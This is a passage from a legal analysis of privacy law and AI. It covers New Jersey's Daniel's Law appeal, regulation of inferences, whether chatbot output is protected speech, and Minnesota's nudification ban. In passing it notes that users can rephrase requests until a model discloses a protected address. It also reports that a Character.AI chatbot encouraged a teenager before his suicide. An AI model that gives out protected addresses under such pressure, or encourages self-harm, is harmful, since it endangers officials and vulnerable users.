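The Third Circuit heard argument in the brokers' appeal in the Atlas cases on 8 July 2025 (Collins, 2025, *Argument on Daniel's Law Centers on the Challenge of Balancing Privacy Concerns*). The main difficulty was whether the law requires fault. Bartle had read it as requiring negligence, so a company that acted reasonably after receiving a notice would owe nothing. The brokers said he effectively "rewrote" the law (Maher, 2025, *NJ Judicial Privacy Law Is Unconstitutional, 3rd Circ. Told*). The Third Circuit asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what the law requires, and the state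 court agreed in October 2025 to answer. At the hearing in March 2026, its justices asked whether the notice requirement was enough to ensure that anyone held liable had been negligent (Law360, *Atlas Data Privacy Corp, et al v. We Inform, LLC, et al*).

On 12 August 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that people suing for actual damages under Daniel's Law do not have to prove the defendant's mental state (Clark Hill, *New Jersey Supreme Court Holds Daniel's Law Contains No Mens Rea Requirement*, 2026). The decision removed part of the basis for Bartle's ruling and sent the case back to the Third Circuit. Law360's *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal* reports that by September the Third Circuit had refused to pause the exchange of evidence in the lawsuits while it considers the First Amendment challenge.

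The Third Circuit now has to decide whether notice is enough without fault. In most cases notice serves much the same purpose as a fault requirement, because a company that has received a letter knows whose address it must remove. The two differ when a company tries to comply and fails, perhaps because a supplier's next update restores the address. In *Florida Star* the Court objected to liability that ignores how reasonably a publisher behaved, and the brokers can now make the same objection to New Jersey's law. Even so, notice was Urbanski's main reason for distinguishing New Jersey's law from West Virginia's, and the Fourth Circuit's ruling leaves that distinction in place.

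### Which test should apply?

The brokers want the Third Circuit to strike down the law on its face as a content-based restriction on true speech. The New Jersey Attorney General (2025) argues for a less demanding test on the grounds that laws protecting privacy at home have long coexisted with the First Amendment, that most of the law's applications affect only commercial speech, and that the law is content-neutral. The state also points out that the brokers chose a facial challenge, which must meet a high standard.

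EPIC (2025) argues for intermediate scrutiny at most. It reads *Sorrell* as a case about viewpoint discrimination, much as Richards does, and warns that the brokers' theory would make nearly every data protection law unconstitutional. Ciolli (2026) goes further in a law journal article with a part headed "Unwarranted First Amendment Scrutiny". *Ex-Law Officer Urges 4th Circ. To Uphold W.Va. Privacy Law* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Jackson tried to avoid strict scrutiny in the Fourth Circuit by arguing that the West Virginia law covers speech "integral" to criminal conduct. The court struck down the law anyway.

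The neutrality argument is the weakest of these, since nobody can tell whether New Jersey's law applies to a page without reading it. Jackson's argument works for someone who posts a judge's address with a call to attack her, but a people-search site has no such purpose. The historical argument is better, because privacy at home has the kind of long history that *Chiles* requires. In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), for example, the Court let a town ban picketing aimed at a single house. But that ban was a neutral rule about where people protest, and a directory entry does not disturb anyone until somebody acts on it.

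EPIC's warning about other privacy laws is serious but overstated. HIPAA, which the Court set apart in *Sorrell*, covers information that patients give in confidence. The laws most at risk restrict true facts that anyone may lawfully collect, and laws on AI inferences from public posts would be among them.

The Third Circuit could also avoid choosing a general test by finding that the brokers have not justified a facial challenge. Lower courts can still hear narrower claims. In April 2026, a federal court upheld the New Jersey law as applied to Sterling Data, a company that raises money for Democrats, even though the law regulates political speech in that setting (Bloomberg Law's *New Jersey Daniel's Law Ruled Constitutional in Free Speech Suit* (2026)).

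### Drafting a law for AI systems

Suppose a state made AI developers pay $1,000 each time a model gave a user an official's home address. A developer would be in a worse position than Whitepages under Section E because it cannot know which of the millions of people who appear in its model's outputs once worked as police officers. It would probably train the model to refuse almost all requests for addresses. The model would then refuse stalkers, but also tenants who need to send legal papers to their landlords.

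A notice requirement would meet that objection, but it is harder to apply to a model than to a website, which can delete one entry. If the model finds the address by searching the web, the developer can filter its answers. If it learned the address in training, the developer has no single entry to delete and must rely on a filter or further training. If it works the address out from photos and remarks about a commute, the system contains no address until the model produces it. To recognise the address in an answer, the developer must know it, so the official has to disclose what the law is meant to hide, and every developer would then hold a list of judges' homes. A state could keep the list itself and let companies check answers against it, but the checks could reveal to the state whom people were asking about.

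A fault requirement matters more for AI models because their compliance is uneven. A filter may catch a full address but miss one spread across driving directions, and a persistent user may keep rephrasing a request until the model reveals the address. Under a rule like New Jersey's, which has no mental state requirement, a developer could owe $1,000 for each disclosure after a notice, however careful it had been. Minnesota's law on AI tools that undress people in photos also imposes strict liability and is open to a similar objection.

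A safer statute would make a developer liable only if it received a notice and then failed to take reasonable steps. The legislature should write that standard into the text, because Bartle tried to read it into New Jersey's law and the state court interpreted the law differently. Requiring recklessness for punitive damages would be safer still. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state must prove at least recklessness to convict someone for making threats, even though the First Amendment doesn't protect threats.

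Writing an exemption for news reporting is harder. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) and other news organisations supported the companies in the Fourth Circuit, and the committee's *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026) objects that West Virginia's law has no exemption for reporting. A legislature that exempted only recognised newspapers would face the argument that defeated Vermont in *Sorrell*, that the law favours some speakers over others. It would also leave out people like the volunteers who identify masked agents. An exemption for matters of public concern avoids that problem, but a model would have to judge, in the middle of a conversation, whether a user's question qualifies.

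Kratovil's story suggests a simpler rule for many cases, under which the model could name the town but not the street and number. The law would still need an exemption for some research. For example, a reporter checking whether a judge claimed a tax break on a house that she rents out needs the exact address, though the story may not need to print it.

A legislature could copy Section H, under which a court first orders the developer to stop and awards damages only if the developer disobeys. The legislature should also define what counts as one violation, because millions of people may ask one model the same question, and a minimum award for each answer could lead to damages out of proportion to any harm. It could borrow Illinois's limit of one recovery per person. A fixed cap would also help with lawsuits like Atlas's, in which one company collects thousands of small claims.

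The Daniel's Laws would not apply to a model that gets the address wrong, because they cover only the homes of the officials they protect. A state has more freedom to regulate false addresses, since *Daily Mail* protects only truthful information. If a model wrongly infers from a judge's photos that she lives at number 14 instead of number 41, the family at number 14 is in danger but has no claim under either state's law.

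## Bans on the inference itself: California, the EU and a hypothetical state ban

The Daniel's Laws protect facts that someone could look up. An AI model can also reach a conclusion that no record contains, such as that the forum writer has diabetes, and a few legislatures have started to write laws about such conclusions. California lets people see what companies have inferred about them, and the European Union (EU) bans some inferences. The data industry has objected on constitutional grounds to American proposals to regulate sensitive inferences from public data, and most of those proposals have failed.

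### California's right to see an inference

The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect in 2020. Blanke (2022), in *The CCPA, “Inferences Drawn,” and Federal Preemption*, calls it the first American statute to include inferences in its definition of personal information. The definition covers inferences that a business draws from other personal information to "create a profile about a consumer" that reflects traits such as preferences, attitudes or intelligence.

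The Act lets consumers ask for the information a business has "collected" about them, and it was unclear whether that included conclusions the business had reached by itself. Kevin Kiley, a state legislator, asked the attorney general. Bonta and Lee (2022), in *Opinion No. 20-303*, answered that it did. They reasoned that the Act refers to information collected *about* a consumer, which is broader than information collected *from* one. A business must therefore disclose an inference on request if it meets two conditions:

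1. The business drew it from a kind of information that the Act lists, such as purchases, online activity, location or property records.
2. The business used it to create a profile, which Bonta and Lee took to mean predicting some trait of the consumer.

The second condition leaves out inferences that have no bearing on a person's traits. A shop that works out a customer's nine-digit zip code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it has nothing to disclose. The first condition matters more for AI, because the list includes public records. A business that studies tax rolls need not give the consumer the rolls, which the Act exempts, but it must disclose what it concluded from them. California therefore treats a conclusion as personal information even if every fact behind it is public.

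While the state was writing regulations under the Act, companies objected that disclosing inferences could expose trade secrets. Bonta and Lee replied that nobody had offered a concrete example. An algorithm might be a trade secret, but the consumer receives only its result. A business that withholds an inference on this ground must prove that the inference itself is a trade secret and explain the refusal in terms the consumer can understand.

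Access gives consumers only limited control. The Act's right to delete covers information that a business collected from the consumer, so the distinction that gave people access to inferences may also keep them from having those inferences deleted. Consumers can sue only over data breaches, and an attorney general's opinion does not bind the courts. A 2020 ballot measure added a right to correct inaccurate information, but Blanke points out that errors are hard to find when companies store inferences alongside collected data without marking the difference, because later users will mistake a guess for a verified fact.

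California's rule is a mild regulation of speech. A company may still draw any conclusion about a consumer and may sell it unless the consumer opts out. The consumer is the only person to whom the company must disclose it.

### Inferences from public sources

State privacy acts generally exempt publicly available information. The exemption spares search engines and directories from deletion requests about public records, and it keeps the acts from conflicting with the Supreme Court's rule in *Daily Mail*. But it doesn't settle how to treat conclusions that a company draws from exempt facts. If an inference counts as public whenever its sources are public, a company may read the forum writer's posts, infer that the writer has diabetes and sell that inference, and the privacy act will not apply at any stage.

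Legislators in three states tried to close that gap. Maine's bill, LD 1977, would have excluded an inference from its definition of publicly available information if the inference revealed sensitive data and a company had made it exclusively from "multiple independent sources" of such information. Washington's HB 1671 contained nearly the same clause. People could then have told a company to delete the inference or stop selling it. The clause might still not have covered the forum writer, because one person's posts on one forum are arguably a single source. Khan and colleagues' profiling system worked from that kind of history.

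Both bills failed. Maine's passed the House in April 2024 but lost 18 to 15 in the Senate, according to EPIC's *Maine Legislature Fails to Enact Privacy Law* (2024). EPIC also reports that a later privacy bill fell five votes short in the Maine House in April 2026. HB 1671 passed its first committee in February 2025 and died in March 2026, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. More than 20 states have adopted privacy laws based on a model that Washington legislators first proposed in 2019, but Washington has not, according to GeekWire's *Washington state pioneered a privacy model for the nation*.

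The Senate's version of Vermont's bill, S.71, included Maine's clause on sensitive inferences, but the law as passed, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026), omits it. The governor signed the Act on 16 June 2026 and it takes effect in 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026). The Act kept some narrower exclusions. A profile that a people-search site compiles from public records does not count as publicly available information, and neither does any inference drawn from that profile. Personal data that a company creates by combining public information with other personal data is also excluded.

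In another way, Vermont's Act goes further than California's. A company needs consent to process sensitive data, which includes data revealing sexual orientation, immigration status or a health condition. It also includes "consumer health data", meaning any personal data that a company uses to identify someone's health condition. A record of buying glucose tablets, for example, becomes sensitive data when a company uses it to look for people with diabetes.

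It is unclear whether the consent rule covers an inference drawn only from public posts. The forum writer never made a diagnosis public, so the exemption, read literally, does not apply to an inferred one. Bonta and Lee read California's exemption that way. A company would answer that Vermont's legislators removed a clause that would have settled the question against the company. Vermont's attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, will have to take a position first.

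### The industry's argument

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group with nearly 400 members, opposed the inference clauses in all three states. Courts accept that the Constitution generally protects people's right to repeat facts in public records. In *Serious Concerns with LD 1977* (2024), SIIA argues that this protection also covers what people infer from those facts.

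SIIA gives the example of a reporter who is looking for a fugitive named John Smith, compares court filings, real estate records and newspaper articles, and infers that Smith is living in Wisconsin. In SIIA's view, the conclusion is an opinion until the reporter confirms it and a fact afterwards, and the First Amendment protects publishing it in both cases. A state cannot easily answer this argument, because a company can invoke the freedom to hold mistaken opinions if the inference is wrong and the freedom to tell the truth if it is right.

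In its letter to Vermont legislators, the trade group SIIA (2026) also argues that a clause covering only sensitive inferences is content-based, because whether it applies to a conclusion depends on what that conclusion reveals about a person.

Banks and insurers use inferences from public records to check identities, detect fraud and screen customers against sanctions lists. SIIA's letter also argues that if people could delete such inferences, a fraudster could delete the warning about himself. SIIA's *Data Broker White Paper* (2024) adds that the Federal Bureau of Investigation and local police use brokers' products to find suspects, victims and witnesses. This is a strong point against a consent rule without exceptions, because a suspect has good reason to refuse.

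### Replies to the industry

Calling an unconfirmed inference an opinion, as SIIA does, doesn't by itself protect it. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court declined to create a separate protection for anything labelled opinion and let libel suits proceed over statements that imply provably false facts. Whether John Smith lives in Wisconsin and whether the forum writer has diabetes are questions of fact. A company that sells a false label is therefore making a factual mistake, which a state has more room to regulate. But this argument doesn't help defend a ban on correct inferences, which are the ones most likely to expose a secret.

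A better reply is that a reporter's right to publish an inference does not show that every use of an inference deserves the same protection. SIIA's reporter publishes a conclusion about a fugitive, but a company may use its conclusions to set prices or screen tenants without telling anyone. In its brief on New Jersey's law, EPIC urges courts to judge data protection laws case by case. Inference laws need that treatment because one clause can cover both publishing a conclusion and using it privately to make decisions about people.

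SIIA's position is also less absolute than its argument. It told Vermont's legislators that they could keep the exclusion for biometric data that companies gather without people's consent, which it said raised "distinct concerns". But a company can compute a faceprint from a photo that anyone may view, as Clearview does. If a state may regulate that calculation, the public origin of the data does not settle whether the state may regulate other calculations. SIIA could answer that a faceprint is used to find records and is not a claim about the person. That is a fair distinction, but it depends on the kind of inference, not on whether the sources are public.

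*Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (Solow-Niederman, 2022) gives a deeper reason to doubt that a conclusion drawn from public facts is itself public. Privacy law usually considers two parties, the person who gives up data and the company that collects it. Machine learning involves a third, because a company can train a model on some people's data and apply it to others. The forum writer's posts point to diabetes only if one knows what people with diabetes tend to buy and ask, and the model learns that from strangers' data. Consent is therefore a weaker remedy, because the writer has no say over that data.

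In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt propose that companies should have to justify inferences that invade privacy, damage reputations, or are hard to verify but used for important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate. The person could challenge the result afterwards. The proposal addresses Blanke's concern that an accurate inference, like Target's pregnancy prediction, may be as dangerous as an inaccurate one. Target's program would pass a test of accuracy alone, but Wachter and Mittelstadt would also ask whether shopping data is an acceptable basis for inferring a pregnancy.

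Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote their proposal mainly for European law. An American court would almost certainly reject it if it covered reporters, because officials would be deciding which conclusions were acceptable before publication. It would be easier to defend if applied to insurers and lenders, because their decisions about customers are conduct. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already lets job applicants dispute a consumer report, and the proposal would extend this to the reasoning behind a score.

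### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, forbids some inferences altogether. Article 5 lists practices that, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the legislature considers incompatible with fundamental rights and EU values. Two of its bans concern inference directly:

- Nobody may sell or use an AI system to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
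- Nobody may sell or use a system that sorts individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban does not cover labelling lawfully acquired sets of images or sorting biometric data in law enforcement.

The bans have applied since February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves both unchanged. The amendment added two new bans on AI systems that generate sexual images, one for images of identifiable people who have not consented and one for child sexual abuse material. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

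According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the European Commission's guidelines confine Article 5's emotion ban to inferences from biometric data. An employer may not use AI to detect anger in the voices of its call centre staff, but the ban does not stop it from using a model to search their emails for resentment. The ban on inferring traits has the same limit. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a social media platform that guesses users' sexual orientation from their photos to choose advertisements. Guessing it from their posts would not break Article 5. The list of traits does not include health or immigration status, so the forum writer's profile falls entirely outside the ban.

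The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers some of what Article 5 leaves out. It forbids processing data that reveals a person's health, sexual orientation or other sensitive traits unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban also covers data that reveals such a trait indirectly. The case concerned officials in Lithuania whose declarations of interests named their partners, which let readers infer the officials' sexual orientation. Another exception covers sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public", but asking a forum about storing glucose tablets does not obviously make a diagnosis public.

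### How European courts weigh the two rights

A European court hearing a company's challenge to Article 5 would weigh rights on both sides. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression in Article 11 and private life and personal data in Articles 7 and 8, so the court would decide whether the legislature struck a fair balance between them. In the United States, freedom of speech is a constitutional right, but privacy from private companies is usually only an interest that the government can assert.

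The Charter allows a law to limit a right if the limit respects the essence of that right, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate, meaning that it is suitable and necessary and its benefits outweigh the harm to the right. Canadian courts use a similar test from *Oakes*, which Feasby applied to Clearview in Alberta. A law is not suspect under this test merely because it singles out a subject. Article 5's list of traits would expose it to strict scrutiny in an American court, but in Europe the list makes the article easier to justify, because a short list restricts less expression than a general ban would.

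The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty with its own rights to private life and expression, has balanced those rights in a way that let a state restrict the publication of public data. In *Satakunnan Markkinapörssi Oy and Satamedia Oy v. Finland* (2017), two Finnish companies had published the taxable income of about 1.2 million people and offered it by text message. Tax data is public in Finland, so anyone could have asked the authorities for it, but Finland barred the companies from publishing it in bulk. The court found no violation of their freedom of expression. It accepted that data can be open to public inspection and still deserve protection from mass distribution, whereas SIIA's argument depends on the opposite view.

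Balancing sometimes favours speech over privacy. European judges give strong protection to reporting that contributes to a debate of general interest, particularly about politicians, and the GDPR requires member states to make exemptions for journalism where they are needed. Article 5's inference bans would probably survive a challenge because they are narrow and mostly affect commercial and workplace systems. Employers who can no longer use AI to infer employees' moods can still ask them how they feel. The European approach makes results harder to predict, since each depends on how judges weigh the facts.

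### A hypothetical ban

Suppose an American state passed this law: "No person may use an artificial intelligence system to infer another person's sexual orientation, health or immigration status without that person's consent." The state would argue that the law regulates a computing process and that Illinois courts accepted such a rule for faceprints. The comparison is weak because Illinois restricts measuring a face regardless of what the measurement reveals, while this law restricts only conclusions about three subjects. Most courts that treated the law as a restriction on speech would find it content-based. The outcome could still depend on who challenged the law.

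Suppose a life insurance company buys shopping records, uses a model to estimate which applicants have diabetes and charges them more. This is the state's strongest case, and it would very likely win, because a premium is a price and states already regulate what insurers may consider when they set one. A court would probably treat any burden on speech as incidental and apply rational-basis review or intermediate scrutiny, and the law would pass either. The insurer could cite *Sorrell*, but the Vermont law in that case interfered with what salespeople told doctors, and the insurer has no message to protect. Requiring consent is also a modest burden, because applicants already fill in forms. The main weakness in the state's case is that the law forbids making the estimate even if the company uses it only to study death rates, which looks more like research. A rule against using the estimate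 to set a price or refuse a policy would avoid this problem. Vermont's 2026 Act exempts insurers, so a state that copied it would have to drop that exemption to reach this company.

A data broker infers from open forum posts which people probably have diabetes and sells their names to anyone who wants to advertise to them. This is the hardest of the four cases to predict. A judge who followed *Trans Union* would treat the list as a purely private matter and apply intermediate scrutiny, and the state would probably win. A judge bound by the Fourth Circuit's decision on home addresses would probably apply strict scrutiny. The broker could then point to milder rules, including one that Vermont has already adopted. From 2027, brokers there must verify who their buyers are, ask what they want the data for, and refuse to sell if they have reasonable grounds to expect illegal use. That rule would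 make a ban on inference without consent hard to defend as the least restrictive option. The ban has about an even chance of surviving, and the outcome depends heavily on where the broker sues.

Redrafting would help the state most here. A ban limited to inferences from records that customers gave a pharmacy or health app would rest on the company's privileged access to those records, and *Trans Union* is also best read as resting on such access. But brokers could still mine public posts, so the forum writer would lose protection. The state could give people in that position a right to have their names removed on request, since the judges found that West Virginia's law lacked notice.

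The Constitution requires a member of the House of Representatives to have been a US citizen for at least seven years. Suppose a reporter uses AI to compare a candidate's old campaign biographies, court records and interviews, and concludes that the candidate became a citizen too recently. The hypothetical state ban forbids this inference unless the candidate consents. The ban would almost certainly fail here under strict scrutiny or the *Daily Mail* line of cases, because the conclusion is about a matter of public concern, the sources are lawful, and the candidate could block an investigation into their own eligibility. A story that revealed a politician's sexual orientation would be a harder case, because its public importance might be slight, but a court would still hesitate to let a legislature forbid the research.

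An exemption for journalists would solve only part of the problem. Vermont's Act exempts the noncommercial activity of people connected with newspapers and similar publications, which might not cover a lone blogger. California instead excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public concern from its definition of personal information. That wording protects both bloggers and reporters, but it leaves judges to decide what counts as a matter of public concern.

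**A chatbot user.** A woman whose neighbour has lost her hair and stopped driving asks a chatbot whether the neighbour might be having chemotherapy and what meals would be suitable to bring. A man asks the same chatbot whether another neighbour's accent, working hours and van suggest that he is in the country illegally, because he wants to report him. The hypothetical state ban applies equally to both. Each user is at home trying to form a belief about someone else, which is close to the private thought that the Supreme Court protected in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), when it held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. The state would probably lose to either user under strict scrutiny. It would have a better chance against the company that runs the chatbot, but that depends on how far the First Amendment protects an AI system's answers, which is less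 settled.

The EU avoids this conflict by exempting people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the Act's duties for users. An American state could do the same, or could follow Vermont, whose Act applies mostly to businesses that handle the data of thousands of people. Either choice leaves the second man free to ask his question. If he harasses his neighbour, the state can punish the harassment without having to prove what a chatbot told him.

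### Redrafting the ban

The state also risks a facial challenge, because a ban on what any "person" may infer covers far more private individuals, such as curious neighbours, than insurance companies. A trade group could win by pointing to the ban's effect on those individuals, and the court would then strike it down for insurers too.

The word "infer" is also a problem because it arguably covers a chatbot that suggests sugar-free recipes to someone who mentioned insulin, even if the chatbot keeps no record of the health condition it inferred. A law could avoid this by adopting California's second condition and applying only when a business adds the inference to a profile or acts on it. That law would allow the recipe suggestions but still ban the insurer's risk score.

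A state that accepted these points could replace the single ban with three rules for businesses:

1. A business may not use an inference about a person's health, sexual orientation or immigration status to set a price or to refuse insurance, credit, housing or a job, unless the person consents or another law requires the business to consider that trait.
2. A business that receives personal data in order to provide a service may not sell sensitive conclusions drawn from that data without consent.
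3. A business that keeps inferences in a profile must show them to the person on request, mark them as inferences and let the person dispute them.

The first rule resembles a discrimination law, and the state could very probably defend it. It needs its final exception because employers must check that new staff may work in the country. The state's defense of the second is less certain because the rule singles out sensitive subjects and restricts a sale, but it rests on a relationship the customer chose. The third applies to inferences on every subject, which makes it look more neutral, but it requires businesses to disclose things and so raises a separate compelled speech question.

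None of these rules would stop a company from inferring that the forum writer has diabetes, keeping that inference, or selling it to a marketer. A state could add a fourth rule requiring consent for the sale, but that rule would face the same free speech challenge as in the broker's case, and the state would have about an even chance of winning. The state would do better to put the consent rule in a separate section and specify that the other rules remain in force if a court strikes it down.

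## AI answers as speech: Character.AI and Minnesota's nudification law

When a woman asks a chatbot whether her neighbour might be having chemotherapy, nobody at the company that runs it writes the answer or knows that it exists. If the answer is therefore nobody's speech, a state could limit it much like other product features, without having to pass the tests that Vermont's law failed in *Sorrell*. If the answer is the company's speech, or if the woman's right to read it gets the same protection, a ban on guessing at other people's illnesses is a content-based law and will often fail.

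American courts have barely begun to choose between these views. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's words as speech. A federal appeals court now has a case about a Minnesota law on AI image tools. That case raises the same question and a separate one about how careful a developer has to be.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking with one that played a queen from *Game of Thrones*. In their last conversation, in February 2024, he wrote about coming home to her, and the chatbot encouraged him. He then killed himself. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and others, including Google, claiming among other things that the app was a defective product.

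The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, relying mainly on the right of the app's users to receive speech. They compared the suit to older ones that blamed songs or games for a death. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused. She agreed that the company could raise its users' rights, but wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and that she was not prepared at that stage to hold that they are. She also let the product liability claims go ahead, as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas in the conversations.

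Conway held only that these defendants had not yet shown that a chatbot's output is protected speech, which is narrower than her most quoted line suggests. She could have changed her mind later in the case, but the parties settled in 2026 before she or any appeals court returned to the question. Another company could therefore make the same argument with better support, even in the same court.

### Is anyone speaking?

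Some scholars think Conway's doubts were justified. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, goes through everyone who might be speaking when a model answers and rules each of them out:

- **The model** has no constitutional rights.
- **The developer** builds a system that can say almost anything, including much that its staff know nothing about or would reject. Salib's small proof is to ask a model for its favourite number. There is no end to the possible answers, and a given programmer would disagree with nearly all of them.
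- **The user** asks a question in order to get something new, so the answer is no more the user's speech than a friend's reply would be.
- **The company** has speech rights only on behalf of the people who make it up, and none of them said the words.

Salib accepts that free speech doctrine still limits how governments may regulate AI output. People listen to that output and use it to write and think, so a law that limits it burdens those activities. But courts treat such burdens as indirect, and apply intermediate scrutiny or something milder. That would leave room for the laws Salib has in mind, which would stop models from helping someone make a pandemic virus or attack a power grid.

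Salib's argument fits the question about the neighbour well, because no one at the company believes that she is having chemotherapy or decided to say so. It fits badly when a person or company adopts what the model produced. A broker that has a model read forum posts and then sells a list of probable diabetics is telling its customers something in its own name, and so is a reporter who publishes a model's conclusion about a candidate's citizenship. It should not matter that software did the reading. Salib's theory would therefore help a state regulate chatbots, but would do little to help it regulate companies that trade in profiles.

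Salib also relies on the technical claim that it is nearly impossible to build a generative AI whose outputs reliably express its maker's thoughts. That claim was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because developers publish long documents about how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. If a company trains its chatbot to refuse to guess at a stranger's health, the refusal expresses the company's view fairly exactly, though an answer on a subject the company never considered does not.

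### Moody and the developer as editor

Developers who claim speech rights of their own rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which trade groups challenged Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses something when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. Three justices called that part of the opinion nonbinding because the Court did not need it to decide the case.

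Before *Moody*, Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the rights of a model's creators may protect its output. They put more weight on users' rights to read that output and to use it in their own speech. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, makes both arguments more forcefully. Barthold argues that an AI company acts as an editor when it selects training data, decides what the model should aim for and sets limits on its answers.

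Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in *Moody*, but she doubted in a concurrence that its reasoning covers every algorithm. If people at a platform decide to remove posts that take a certain position, and engineers write a program to find those posts, the program carries out a human choice. Barrett asked whether any person with First Amendment rights has chosen to exclude a particular opinion if the platform instead tells a large language model to remove whatever it classifies as hateful. She left the question open. Kagan's majority opinion also set aside feeds that respond only to how users behave.

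In *Garcia*, Conway drew on Barrett's opinion. Barthold argues that it is legally wrong and unworkable to protect an output only if a human choice lies behind it. The workability objection has some force, because a judge applying Barrett's distinction would need to know what a developer trained its model to say on each subject, and the developer may be unable to tell which answers came from which part of the training.

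Even so, the distinction helps make sense of the chemotherapy question. An editor reads, or at least could read, an article before printing it. Nobody chose the model's guess about this neighbour, and the Supreme Court said little in *Moody* about statements that an editor neither wrote nor selected. Claiming the editor's role also creates a legal problem for developers. Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects online services from liability for what other people post, but not for their own speech. A company that argues in one court that every answer is its own expression will find it harder to argue in another that the words came from somebody else.

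### The reader's side

Barthold thinks the best argument for protection starts with the reader, and the case against Salib is strongest here. The federal law in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) let the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Supreme Court struck the requirement down because it burdened his right to receive the magazine. The Court did so even though the magazine's publisher in China could claim no First Amendment rights, on Salib's own account of who has them.

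Salib can answer that listeners have a claim, but that it calls for a milder test. *Lamont* doesn't settle whether the test should be milder, because the Court decided it before the modern levels of scrutiny took shape. It does rule out the state's simplest argument, that a sentence nobody wrote has no constitutional protection. A state would still have to justify keeping the sentence from someone who wants to read it.

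How much justification a restriction needs may depend on what the information is about. The cases Barthold cites are about religious leaflets, union speeches, foreign propaganda, drug prices and access to social media, and none is about a stranger's private life. The closest is *Stanley v. Georgia*, which concerned obscene films kept at home, and Barthold concedes that parts of that opinion rest on the privacy of the home and not on a general right to information. The department stores that wanted Trans Union's marketing lists were willing readers too, but the D.C. Circuit let the FTC stop the sales because the lists concerned purely private matters.

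A court that followed *Trans Union* could therefore accept that a chatbot's answers are speech and still apply intermediate scrutiny to a rule about strangers' illnesses, which is roughly the result Salib would reach. The dispute over whether output is speech matters most in courts that, like the Fourth Circuit, apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws even when the laws protect private facts.

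Neither side's theory protects an insurer's score that nobody reads. Barthold's theory protects listeners, and the score has none, while on Salib's view it also has no speaker. The insurer would have to rely on something like Bambauer's right to create knowledge.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

A nudification tool takes a photo of a clothed person and generates a realistic picture of that person naked. This is close to drawing an inference, since the model adds a detail about the person that the photo does not show. But the model invents that detail, and the test under Minnesota's law is whether the picture looks real, not whether it is accurate.

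The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudify" by two conditions:

1. Someone alters or generates an image or video so that it shows an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show.
2. The result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

Minnesota's law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images with it or nudifying images for them. It also bans advertising such a service. The law exempts tools that require substantial skill and judgment from a human creator, but it has no exception for images whose subjects consent.

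Victims may sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The attorney general may seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The text does not require proof that the company knew about the image or was careless in failing to prevent it.

Minnesota's law applies as soon as a tool makes a fake sexual image, even if only the user who requested it sees it, while many similar laws apply when someone shares the image. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) defends this choice by arguing that the person in the photo is harmed at the moment of nudification. If courts accept that, a legislature could argue that a person is also harmed when a model infers their illness, before anyone else learns of it.

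### xAI's lawsuit so far

The law passed with one vote against it, and the governor signed it on 7 May 2026. xAI, whose Grok chatbot includes an image tool called Grok Imagine, challenged it on 27 July, five days before it took effect. The company has also sued over the duties that Colorado places on AI companies. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the Minnesota law on 31 July and again on 4 September. In the September ruling, quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), he wrote that a company that really feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, and he found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State".

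The ruling does not resolve any question about AI and speech. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, Frank did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that he said he would address the First Amendment later. It also reports that the US Justice Department supported xAI, and that the ACLU of Minnesota and FIRE thought some of the law's language went too far.

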